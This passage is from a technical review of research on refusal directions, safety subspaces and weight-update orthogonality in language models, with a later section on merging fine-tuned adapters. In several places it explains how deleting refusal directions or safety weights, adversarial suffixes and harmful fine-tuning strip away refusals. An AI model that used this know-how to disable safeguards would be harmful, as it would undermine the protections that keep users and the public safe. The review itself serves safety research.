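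Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the directions toward the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Results also varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. Two representationally independent directions don't change each other's strength, but they aren't behaviorally independent because both control refusal, so protecting one during fine-tuning would leave the other open to change.

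A right angle between two directions is not sufficient for them to have largely separate effects, and it is not necessary either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two directions in Gemma-2-9B, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusals connected with questions about the model itself. They are about 75 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.25), yet removing either one selectively reduced its own kind of refusal.

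Whether nearly perpendicular directions have independent effects can depend on the intervention. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that a model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. It increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in similar proportions. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

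Removing the safety direction produced a different result. Refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. One explanation is that the 11 directions feed into a shared mechanism, so a strong push along any of them triggers it, and the others can still trigger it when one is removed.

### Directions that safety training creates

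In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training changes activations, whereas the experiments described so far examined finished models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks, which reduced the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and used singular value decomposition to split the change into perpendicular directions.

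The strongest direction, called the dominant direction, predicted in later layers whether the model would refuse. With ordinary supervised training, a single direction described the change well in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose, peaking around layer 20.

The weaker directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against the dominant direction of layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and supported the dominant direction. A third responded to a phrasing typical of PAIR, an automated attack. Removing it left the model unable to refuse PAIR prompts but still able to refuse other jailbreaks, while removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated refusal.

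So one perpendicular direction had a selective effect. But when Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the weaker directions and left the dominant one alone, the activations' component along the dominant direction still changed, and the model refused less. The weaker directions feed into the dominant one in later layers, much as r feeds into v in the small example.

Singular value decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, whatever the data, so the right angles between Pan and colleagues' directions aren't themselves evidence of anything. The suppression result is also hard to interpret, because suppression moved the dominant component of harmful prompts away from the values for harmless prompts, yet refusals fell. A larger component along the dominant direction therefore doesn't always mean more refusal.

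### Whether the ordinary inner product is the right measure

All these angles depend on the ordinary inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that it may be the wrong measure. At the end of a language model, each possible next word has a vector γ, and the word's score is the inner product λ·γ, where λ is the final activation. If you multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transpose of A's inverse, all the scores stay the same, but the angles between the γ vectors can change.

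Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the word vectors, and the final activation is (3, 2). The inner products are 3 and 2. If we multiply the word vectors by A = [1 1; 0 1] and the activation by the inverse transpose of A, the concept directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the activation becomes (3, −1). The inner products are still 3 and 2, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the angle between the concepts falls from 90 degrees to 45. The training loss depends only on the inner products, so it doesn't favor either version.

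Park and colleagues look for a measure that reflects meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and one from English to Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are always perpendicular. Their proposed formula for it is

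⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. The formula rests on the assumption that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word tells you little about a separable concept. It is one choice from a family of possible inner products, and Park and colleagues had no principle for preferring it to the others.

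The formula solves the problem in the example. If the covariance matrix is the identity before the transformation, it is [2 1; 1 1] afterward, and its inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]. The causal inner product of the two concepts is zero before and after the transformation.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, such as male to female and singular to plural. Most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular under their causal inner product, and most were under the ordinary inner product too, so the ordinary one may work reasonably well in some models. In Gemma-2B, though, only the causal inner product captured the meaning of the concepts.

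*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, raises a serious objection to this evidence. It applied the same approach to categories filled with random, unrelated objects and to word vectors from an untrained model, and these looked nearly perpendicular too. Joy and sadness also looked nearly perpendicular, though they ought to point in opposite directions.

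The number of dimensions explains this. With 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and dividing by the covariance pushes vectors further apart. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, agree that this weakens the evidence. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are separable across languages, but such values are weak evidence unless they are clearly smaller than those for random directions.

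Park and colleagues' intervention experiment is more convincing than the angles. Adding their male-to-female direction to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative probability of "King" and "king". Their theory predicts that capitalization will be unaffected because the added direction has an ordinary inner product of zero with the readout direction for capitalization.

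That condition compares a direction the model writes with one it reads, and it still holds after any change of coordinates. In the example, the inner products of 3 and 2 did not change, even though the angle between the concepts did. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a similar point about features that are not perpendicular. If "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy".

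This affects how to protect refusal during fine-tuning. The input-side condition ΔW x = 0 applies the weight update directly to the layer's input activations, so it doesn't depend on which inner product is correct. Output-side protection is harder because the update must not change whatever later layers use to produce refusal. The mean-difference direction shows where activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but later layers may use a different direction for refusal.

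Park and colleagues' theory can't identify the right direction because its guarantees hold only for the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while refusal directions usually come from the middle of the model.

### From activations to weight updates

These experiments changed activations directly. Removing a direction at every layer and word position is a much more targeted intervention than training on math problems. None of the experiments involved fine-tuning a model on harmless data while protecting a refusal direction.

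Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from the residual stream is exactly equivalent to a set of weight updates, each of which writes only along that direction. Let ΔWᵣ be the update for r at some layer and ΔWᵥ the one for v, with r and v perpendicular as before. Then ΔWᵣ adds nothing along v, whatever the input, so it meets the output-side condition for v at every layer. The two updates are therefore also orthogonal as a whole.

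Combined with Wollschläger and colleagues' test, this gives a counterexample in a real language model to the claim that either kind of orthogonality guarantees independence. Removing r weakens v in later layers, even though the equivalent weight update is orthogonal to v in both senses, because the unchanged part of the later weights now receives activations that lack r. The equivalence is not exact for Gemma 2, which rescales each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, but the argument applies to models without this step. Input-side protection of the harmful requests would have blocked the update, because the update gives a nonzero output on any request that would otherwise produce r.

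We lack evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces updates of this kind. Researchers chose r because it controls refusal, but the gradients from 100 math problems may hardly involve it. How much they involve it depends partly on how much the activations for harmful and helpful prompts overlap. Fine-tuning could also move refusal to new directions, so a direction measured beforehand would no longer describe the model. Pan and colleagues compared activations before and after training, which could detect both effects, but they studied training that strengthened refusal. Making the same comparison on a model fine-tuned on harmless data, with and without projection, would show whether the interactions between refusal directions explain the loss of safety.

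## Comparisons of safety, helpful and harmful weight updates

Projection methods assume that safety occupies a part of the weights that other learning can avoid. Experiments that delete parts of a finished model provide the best evidence for this assumption, while the best evidence against it comes from comparing weight updates from different kinds of training.

### Deleting safety weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for safety and little else. They scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its loss gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They scored the weights separately on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions and answers, then selected those that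 ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Setting these weights, less than 3% of the total, to zero raised the smaller model's attack success rate to nearly 100%. Its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so a fall to 50% would remove about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

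Wei and colleagues did less damage to general ability when they deleted output directions instead of single weights. At each layer, they found the directions in which the weights' output was strongest during refusals, and those in which it was strongest during ordinary answers. In one setting, they took the top 6 refusal directions out of 4,096, removed any overlap with the top 96 ordinary directions, and deleted the remainder from the weights. Accuracy stayed at 58%, while attacks succeeded 71% of the time with plain requests and 97% of the time with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimized to defeat refusals.

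Deleting the single strongest refusal direction without first removing its overlap with ordinary abilities reduced accuracy to 38%, about the level of guessing. The directions that matter most for refusal therefore matter for almost everything else too, and only what remains after subtracting them is specific to safety.

Wei and colleagues tried to protect refusal by freezing the highest-scoring safety weights while fine-tuning the model on harmless Alpaca examples, but this helped little with 50 examples. Attack success was 91% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them, and 85% when they froze 67%. Freezing helped more with 10 examples, where freezing 67% of the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23%.

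Freezing weights is a strict kind of orthogonality because the update is zero at every frozen weight, so its inner product with any change confined to those weights is also zero. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning bypasses the frozen weights by creating new pathways through the others.

### Whether the safety weights stay the same

If safety has a fixed location, different sets of harmful requests should identify the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four methods of finding safety regions, including the gradient score above. They ran each method on ten datasets, then divided the number of weights found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one. This ratio is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight is in all ten.

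The ratio for the gradient score was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and the size of the regions. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after Li and colleagues removed weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. The ratio for a method that selects whole rows or columns of weights fell further, from about 0.5 or 0.6 to below 0.2. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of a method that selects whole layers.

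These numbers understate the regions' stability, because a weight must appear in all ten regions to count as shared. Ten regions that each contained a random 95% of the same weights would score only 0.60. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would share almost none, so even a ratio of 0.28 reflects real agreement. But the part specific to safety, which a protection method would most need to find, also depends most on the choice of data. Li and colleagues measured only the consistency of the regions and left how that consistency relates to safe behavior for future work. They also note that two other groups, unlike Wei and colleagues, found that freezing safety regions preserves safety.

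Training can also change which parts of a model make it safe. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually switches off a model's known safety neurons while training it to prefer safe replies, so that the rest of the network has to learn the behavior. It then switches the neurons back on. Afterward, the model depended less on those neurons, and attacks that delete a small set of safety neurons no longer worked. The small, removable safety region in Llama-2 may therefore result from how Meta trained the model.

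### Projecting new updates onto the alignment update

Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each model, they used the strongest output directions of the alignment update as the candidate safety subspace. The alignment update is the difference in weights between the base model and its instruction-tuned version. For two of the models, they also built a candidate from their own safety training.

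They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They split each update, ΔW, into a parallel part, PΔW, and an orthogonal part, (I − P)ΔW, where P projects onto the candidate subspace. They added each part separately to the instruction-tuned model and measured the resulting model's accuracy on grade-school math and its average harmfulness grade on AdvBench.

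Any projection that discards part of an update will weaken its effect, so the experiment needs two controls. Random-K builds the subspace from randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment update instead of the strongest ones, and the other control uses directions from a random matrix. If the strongest directions encoded safety, keeping them should preserve much more of the harmful update's effect than either control, but should give no such advantage for math.

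Ponkshe and colleagues first measured the energy-kept ratio, which is the squared size of PΔW divided by that of ΔW. An update with a component of size 3 inside the subspace and one of size 4 outside it has a ratio of 9/25, or 36%. The ratio rose linearly as they added directions to the subspace, and it was about the same for math and harmful updates and for all three kinds of subspace. So neither update was concentrated in the strongest alignment directions.

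Those directions had a larger effect on behavior, though. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of each update's full effect remained when the parallel projection kept the strongest quarter of the directions. For example, harmful training raised the Llama 2 model's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41, and keeping that quarter raised it to 2.34, which is 36% of the full rise.

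| Model | Math gain, strongest | Math gain, Random-K | Harm rise, strongest | Harm rise, Random-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions amplify helpful and harmful learning equally. The results from the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the strongest directions had a clearer advantage over random ones for harm than for math, which might mean they are partly specific to safety. But the math gains were small, and one percentage point of accuracy is 14% of the full gain in the largest Qwen model, so the difference could easily be noise.

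Instruction tuning had already taught the models math, which would also explain why the alignment directions help with it. The smallest Qwen model solved 21% of the test problems before instruction tuning and 47% after. The alignment update therefore contains much more than safety, and its strongest directions may not be the ones that produce refusals.

The candidates from dedicated safety training should avoid this problem, and Ponkshe and colleagues report the same pattern for them. But the models were still not very safe after that training, which reduced average harmfulness from 4.13 to 3.41 in the smaller Llama model and from 4.27 to 3.54 in the larger one. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the scores by only 0.3 to 0.4. A subspace that protects safety would be hard to detect when the models have so little safety to lose. Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the weight comparisons on a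 Llama 3.2 1B model that they had safety-tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and found no separation there either.

### Removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues used the mixture with 20% harmful data to test whether projection can remove an update's harmful effects and keep its improvement in math. Without projection, training on this mixture raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's math accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. As they removed more of the strongest alignment directions from the update, math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions was worse than removing random ones, because it reduced math accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate.

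The exact rates are unclear, because the tables for this experiment are labeled as the parallel projection and their scores rise with the number of directions. If the label is right, keeping the strongest half of the directions in the same Qwen model preserved a third of the math gain and 42% of the rise in harm, which would also show little separation between the two.

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores changed by no more than about a point across all the projections, so the models had not lost general ability. Refusals of harmless questions stayed at 3% to 6%. Projecting one layer at a time in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model also failed to separate safety from math.

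All of Ponkshe and colleagues' harmfulness results come from updates trained at least partly on harmful data. They don't show whether a projection would preserve refusals during purely harmless training, as most safety methods are meant to do. The team also projected each update after training had finished. Projecting at every step could let the model learn the task in the remaining directions, so it might lose less math ability.

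### Mode Subspace Overlap

Perhaps safety has its own subspace somewhere outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the alignment, math and harmful updates with each other, using a measure called Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). For each update, they take the fewest output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q and Q′ are these directions for two updates, with k and k′ columns, then

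MSO = ‖QᵀQ′‖² / min(k, k′)

The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between the two sets of directions. MSO is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same or one contains the other.

For example, suppose one update's strongest output directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The inner products are 1, 0, 0 and 0.6, so MSO is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. This is barely above the average for random subspaces in d dimensions, which is max(k, k′)/d, or 2/3 here. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their MSO can't be less than 0.5. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the random average for two planes would be about 0.0005, so an MSO of 0.68 would be very strong evidence of shared structure.

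Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The math and harmful updates overlapped the most, and the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair at any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, we might expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap the most, since alignment training builds refusals and harmful training destroys them. When dedicated safety training replaced instruction tuning, the safety and math updates were the closest.

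This is good evidence against the idea that these updates share a dominant safety subspace, but MSO leaves out a lot. It ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an MSO of 1. It also weights every included direction equally, whereas the Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues accounts for how sensitive safety is to each direction. A small part of the harmful update could therefore cause most of the loss of refusal while barely changing MSO.

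MSO also doesn't measure which inputs an update responds to. Suppose safety training adds r aᵀ to a layer, where a is the activation for a harmful request, and math training adds r cᵀ, where c is perpendicular to a. Both updates change the layer's output along r, so their MSO is 1. But the math update doesn't change the output for the harmful request, because r(c·a) = 0. Conversely, the earlier updates S = r aᵀ and N = r′aᵀ have an MSO of 0, although N changes the output for the harmful request.

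### Comparing activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also used MSO to compare the activations that different prompts produce. They ran 5,000 math problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the instruction-tuned models and through versions fine-tuned on the math data or on the mixture. They recorded the activation at every layer for the last generated word. Activations from the math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than activations from the two harmful datasets overlapped with each other. The results were similar with earlier words and with a different set of harmless prompts.

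This result is compatible with the discovery that a single direction can control refusal. If two sets of activations each have 100 dominant directions and differ in only one of them, their MSO is 0.99, and that one direction could still determine whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and survives fine-tuning.

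### Output-side and input-side protection

Most of the weight experiments apply only to output-side constraints, so they don't test methods that protect chosen inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues used PyTorch, which stores a layer's weights with one row per output, so multiplying an update by P on the left restricts the layer's output. Their text refers to right singular vectors, but their equations use the left ones, which are output directions.

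One such method, in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), records a layer's inputs on harmful prompts and finds the directions in which those inputs are close to zero. It then restricts each update to those directions, so the layer's outputs for the recorded prompts barely change. GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), also uses a null space built from harmful prompts. Neither method requires safety to have its own output directions, but both need the activations from harmful prompts to leave enough directions free for the new task. The overlap between math and harmful activations suggests that this could be difficult. MSO alone can't establish that, though, because two sets of activations can share many directions and still leave others free.

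Output-side protection also failed in an experiment that applied it throughout training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied the tendency of models trained on a narrow harmful task to misbehave on unrelated topics. Removing a subspace from the activations during training prevented this broad misalignment, but the model also largely failed to learn the narrow task. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients, so that the trained matrices couldn't learn to write to it, left broad misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the removal.

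The two interventions trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't exact. But the failure of the weight projection is what we would expect from the earlier experiments on refusal directions, in which unchanged later layers passed on the effects of perpendicular changes.

### Other ways to find a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces made from the largest directions of particular updates, which isn't enough to establish their claim that safety isn't linearly separable in language models. Their results agree with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that the strongest refusal directions are also important for general ability. Wei and colleagues saw the selective effect only after they subtracted the general directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues didn't include that step in any of their later projections.

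In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) construct a more useful subspace. They also work on the output side, but they build their projection from each layer's outputs when a model refuses harmful requests. To repair a model that no longer refuses such requests, they first train a safe model on 500 harmful examples and reverse the resulting update. They then project the reversed update onto their subspace, give extra weight to its strongest directions, and add the result to the damaged model.

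In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to classify news articles, adding a safety update projected onto Zhou and colleagues' subspace raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and reduced classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety update without projecting it, reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy. The advantage was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where RESTA already reached 99% refusals with no loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe their subspace as isolated from general ability, and the Llama result partly supports this. But it shows only that adding weights inside the subspace can restore refusals. Fine-tuning outside the subspace could still damage them.

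*Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in a small subspace and push a model in almost the same direction. A few directions would therefore be enough to describe a safety repair, but gradients from other tasks could lie along the same directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues criticize two subspace methods by name, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA. Neither method's team seems to have published a direct reply. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA takes its subspace from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, and replaces an update with its projection onto that subspace when the two differ too much. SafeLoRA's projection resembles the parallel projection in the experiments above, which preserved more of the effect of harmful training than random projections did.

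*LoX* (2025) uses almost the same candidate subspace as Ponkshe and colleagues but proposes that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the strongest alignment directions. That could be true even if those directions also support general learning. Testing it requires a measure that keeps the sign of the overlap, which neither MSO nor the energy-kept ratio does. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) comes closest to answering the evidence of entanglement, which it cites and responds to by describing the weights in a different basis.

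## Combining separately trained weight updates

If two weight updates are independent, adding both to the same model should preserve what each one does alone. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different tasks, adding both updates to the original weights, and comparing the merged model with each copy. If the updates keep their full size, any drop in performance comes from an interaction between them. Comparing the updates' directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, can only suggest whether such an interaction is likely.

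Merging separately trained updates can't show whether a fine-tuning run would drift toward directions that an earlier behavior depends on, because both training runs end before the merge.

### Task arithmetic and weight disentanglement

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of merging as task arithmetic. A task vector τ is the weight update for a whole model. Adding several task vectors should produce a model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one should remove the model's ability to do that task.

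Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the ideal result, which they call weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and the sets don't overlap. For scaling factors α₁, α₂ and so on, a model is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

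A math update would change only the answers to math problems. This is a formula for behavioral independence that doesn't involve angles. It doesn't cover inputs that belong to two tasks, such as a chemistry question that is also a request for a poison.

One proposed explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-classification tasks. They applied the finished task vectors to a linear approximation of the smallest CLIP model. Its average accuracy after merging was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary model, so linearity alone doesn't explain why merging works.

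Training the linear approximation from the start worked better, raising merged accuracy to 76.5% in the smallest model and from 85.1% to 88.5% in the largest. In a linear model, as in the neural tangent kernel regime, each task vector changes the output on x by τ·∇f(x; θ₀), and these changes add up. Disentanglement then requires each task vector to be orthogonal to the output gradients on the other tasks' inputs, which is the condition that Orthogonal Gradient Descent is based on.

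Disentanglement also depends on pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the smallest model reached 48.5% on single tasks but only 5.5% after merging, about the same as before any training.

### Separate input directions for each adapter

An early method for making updates easier to merge came from image generation. In *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models*, Po, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 12 people so that a text-to-image model could draw them. Merging ordinary adapters can blend the faces.

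In the LoRA update BA, Orthogonal Adaptation fixes the input matrix A before training and trains only B. Each adapter draws its 20 input directions at random from one shared set of perpendicular directions, so two adapters rarely share any. Users can therefore train adapters without seeing each other's photographs.

Po and colleagues wanted each update to output zero on the other people's activations, but point out that this is impossible when those activations span the whole input space. Making the input directions perpendicular is a weaker condition. For example, if one adapter responds to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) triggers both.

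Po and colleagues merged adapters in groups of three and used face recognition to check how often the generated images showed the right person. The rate was 74.0% before merging and 74.5% after. With ordinary LoRA adapters, it fell from 68.3% to 9.8%, but those adapters also lacked the special text embeddings that Orthogonal Adaptation uses. Mix-of-Show is a fairer comparison because Po and colleagues describe it as equivalent to their method without orthogonality. Its rate fell from 72.8% to 70.6%, so orthogonality seems to account for a few points. Generating several people in one image also remained difficult.

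### Orthogonality as a symptom

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that merging works when a model uses different features for different tasks. They call this task-feature specialization and use it to explain both disentanglement and orthogonality. Each feature in a layer has a weight vector, and the feature's value is the inner product of that vector with the layer's input.

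Their proof that specialization is sufficient uses the linear approximation. The effect of task j's update on an input from task t is a sum over features:

- If a feature belongs to task j, the output on task t doesn't depend on it, so its gradient is zero.
- If a feature doesn't belong to task j, training on j doesn't change its weight vector.

Every term is therefore zero, and the update has no effect on task t.

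They also argue, less convincingly, that specialization makes the weight vectors of different tasks' features perpendicular. They assume that normalization layers remove correlations between a layer's inputs, but layer normalization only shifts and rescales each activation. They also assume that if two features are correlated, changing one would change the other, although both are calculated from the same input.

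Even if both arguments are correct, they don't show that orthogonality produces disentanglement, because the two could share a cause. Liu and colleagues likewise write that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause of disentanglement". They treat it as a clue that a model has specialized features.

Orthogonal weight vectors are stronger evidence of specialization when they are rarer in models without it. Suppose 20% of models have specialized features, and all of those models have orthogonal weight vectors. If 25% of all models have orthogonal weight vectors, finding them in a model raises the probability that its features are specialized from 20% to 80%. If 95% of all models have them, the probability rises only to about 21%.

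Liu and colleagues found that most angles between weight vectors in a pretrained CLIP model were close to 90 degrees. But high-dimensional random vectors are nearly perpendicular too, so a randomly initialized network would normally have similar angles, and merging failed completely when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from a randomly initialized network.

### How much the OrthoReg penalty helps

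Liu and colleagues turn the clue into a training method, OrthoReg, which adds this penalty for each layer:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

If each column of ΔW holds the change to one feature's weight vector, the penalty is zero when these changes are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The penalty therefore measures orthogonality only within a single update. Two tasks could both learn ΔW = I and have zero penalty, even though their updates would be identical.

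The proof that OrthoReg is beneficial avoids this case by treating the updates as independent random matrices, but such matrices are nearly orthogonal at this size even without a penalty. The proof also assumes that all of a task's examples have nearly the same gradient, so that making another update orthogonal to the task's update is almost as good as making it orthogonal to each gradient.

In practice, OrthoReg made the task vectors more nearly perpendicular and improved merging. The table shows average accuracy on the same kind of eight-task test. The single-task figures are estimates, calculated by dividing the merged model's accuracy by its normalized accuracy, which is its accuracy as a share of the single-task models' accuracy.

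| CLIP model and weights trained | Merged, ordinary | Merged, OrthoReg | Single-task, ordinary | Single-task, OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, all weights | 70.3% | 73.4% | 91% | 78% |
| Largest, all weights | 84.1% | 88.2% | 94% | 88% |
| Smallest, attention only | 78.1% | 80.9% | 90% | 81% |
| Largest, attention only | 87.8% | 90.4% | 94% | 90% |
| Smallest, LoRA on attention | 73.8% | 76.0% | 88% | 88% |
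| Largest, LoRA on attention | 87.0% | 89.2% | 93% | 93% |

OrthoReg improved merged accuracy by 2 to 4 points in these cases. Liu and colleagues emphasize the much larger gains in normalized accuracy, which reached 100% in the largest model, as a sign that interference had almost disappeared. But much of that gain came from weaker single-task models. In the smallest model with all weights trained, the gap between single-task and merged accuracy shrank from about 20 points to 5, and only 3 of those 15 points came from higher merged accuracy.

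The LoRA results are easier to interpret because single-task accuracy didn't fall. But the columns of a low-rank update can't all be perpendicular, since a rank-8 matrix can have at most eight mutually perpendicular nonzero columns. The penalty mainly pushes the update's nonzero singular values toward one, so some of the benefit may come from controlling the update's size and how evenly it is spread across directions. When Liu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, OrthoReg lowered accuracy after merging by 0.3 points for the smallest model and raised it by 0.8 for the other two.

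OrthoReg also made subtracting task vectors more effective. In the smallest model, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 18.6%, compared with 25.1% without the penalty. The model kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test.

### Perpendicular outputs that bring little benefit

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced exact orthogonality and found almost no benefit. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, combines trained adapters while the model generates an image. For two adapters, it randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to one of them, keeps only that adapter's value, and doubles it to keep the average size the same.

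Suppose two adapters produce the outputs (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 2). If the first keeps only entries one and three, the second keeps only entries two and four, and the kept entries are doubled, the outputs become (4, 0, 6, 0) and (0, 8, 0, 4). Their inner product is zero, as it would be for any input. The masked updates are also orthogonal as whole matrices because they have no nonzero rows in common. But each adapter still responds to the other's inputs, and the next layer receives only the sum, (4, 8, 6, 4), which doesn't indicate which adapter produced each entry.

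Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for 30 concepts, such as particular objects, and merged every pair in the image generator SDXL. They compared this method with direct addition and with ordinary dropout, which removes the same share of entries but lets the adapters overlap. Ordinary dropout is the important control because it separates the effect of orthogonality from the damage from discarding half of each output.

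Each method generated 1,740 images. Five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts, and the majority decided each case. Direct addition beat ordinary dropout in 84.0% of cases and orthogonal dropout in 81.3%. Orthogonal dropout beat ordinary dropout in only 52.7%. Five automatic measures of image quality produced the same ranking, with direct addition well ahead and orthogonal dropout slightly ahead of ordinary dropout.

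This is good evidence that making the outputs of two trained adapters perpendicular does little to separate their meanings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interactions between adapters improve the image. But they didn't compare the merged images with images from each adapter alone, so we can't tell how much interference there was to remove. Their CLIP scores compare the methods' images with each other, so two methods could score as similar even if both lost the same concept. The judges also had no training and seem to have favored images of higher quality.

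### Merging language models

Results from language models are more favorable, although the methods differ. In *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) trained adapters in orthogonal subspaces and improved the average performance of the merged adapters on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) orthogonalized updates after training. They split each update into two perpendicular parts, one that rotates the original weights and one that contains everything else. Within each part, they used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to make the updates of five Llama-3.1-8B models perpendicular to one another, then added them. Their merged model averaged 59.2% on the five target tasks, which included math and coding, compared with 57.3% for plain addition and 60.2% for the separate LoRA models. On general tests outside those tasks,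 it scored 39.7%, compared with 40.6% for plain addition.

Gram-Schmidt prevents a direction shared by several updates from being added more than once, which may help even if the updates still affect each other's tasks. The method also rescales the result, so the gain isn't due to orthogonality alone.

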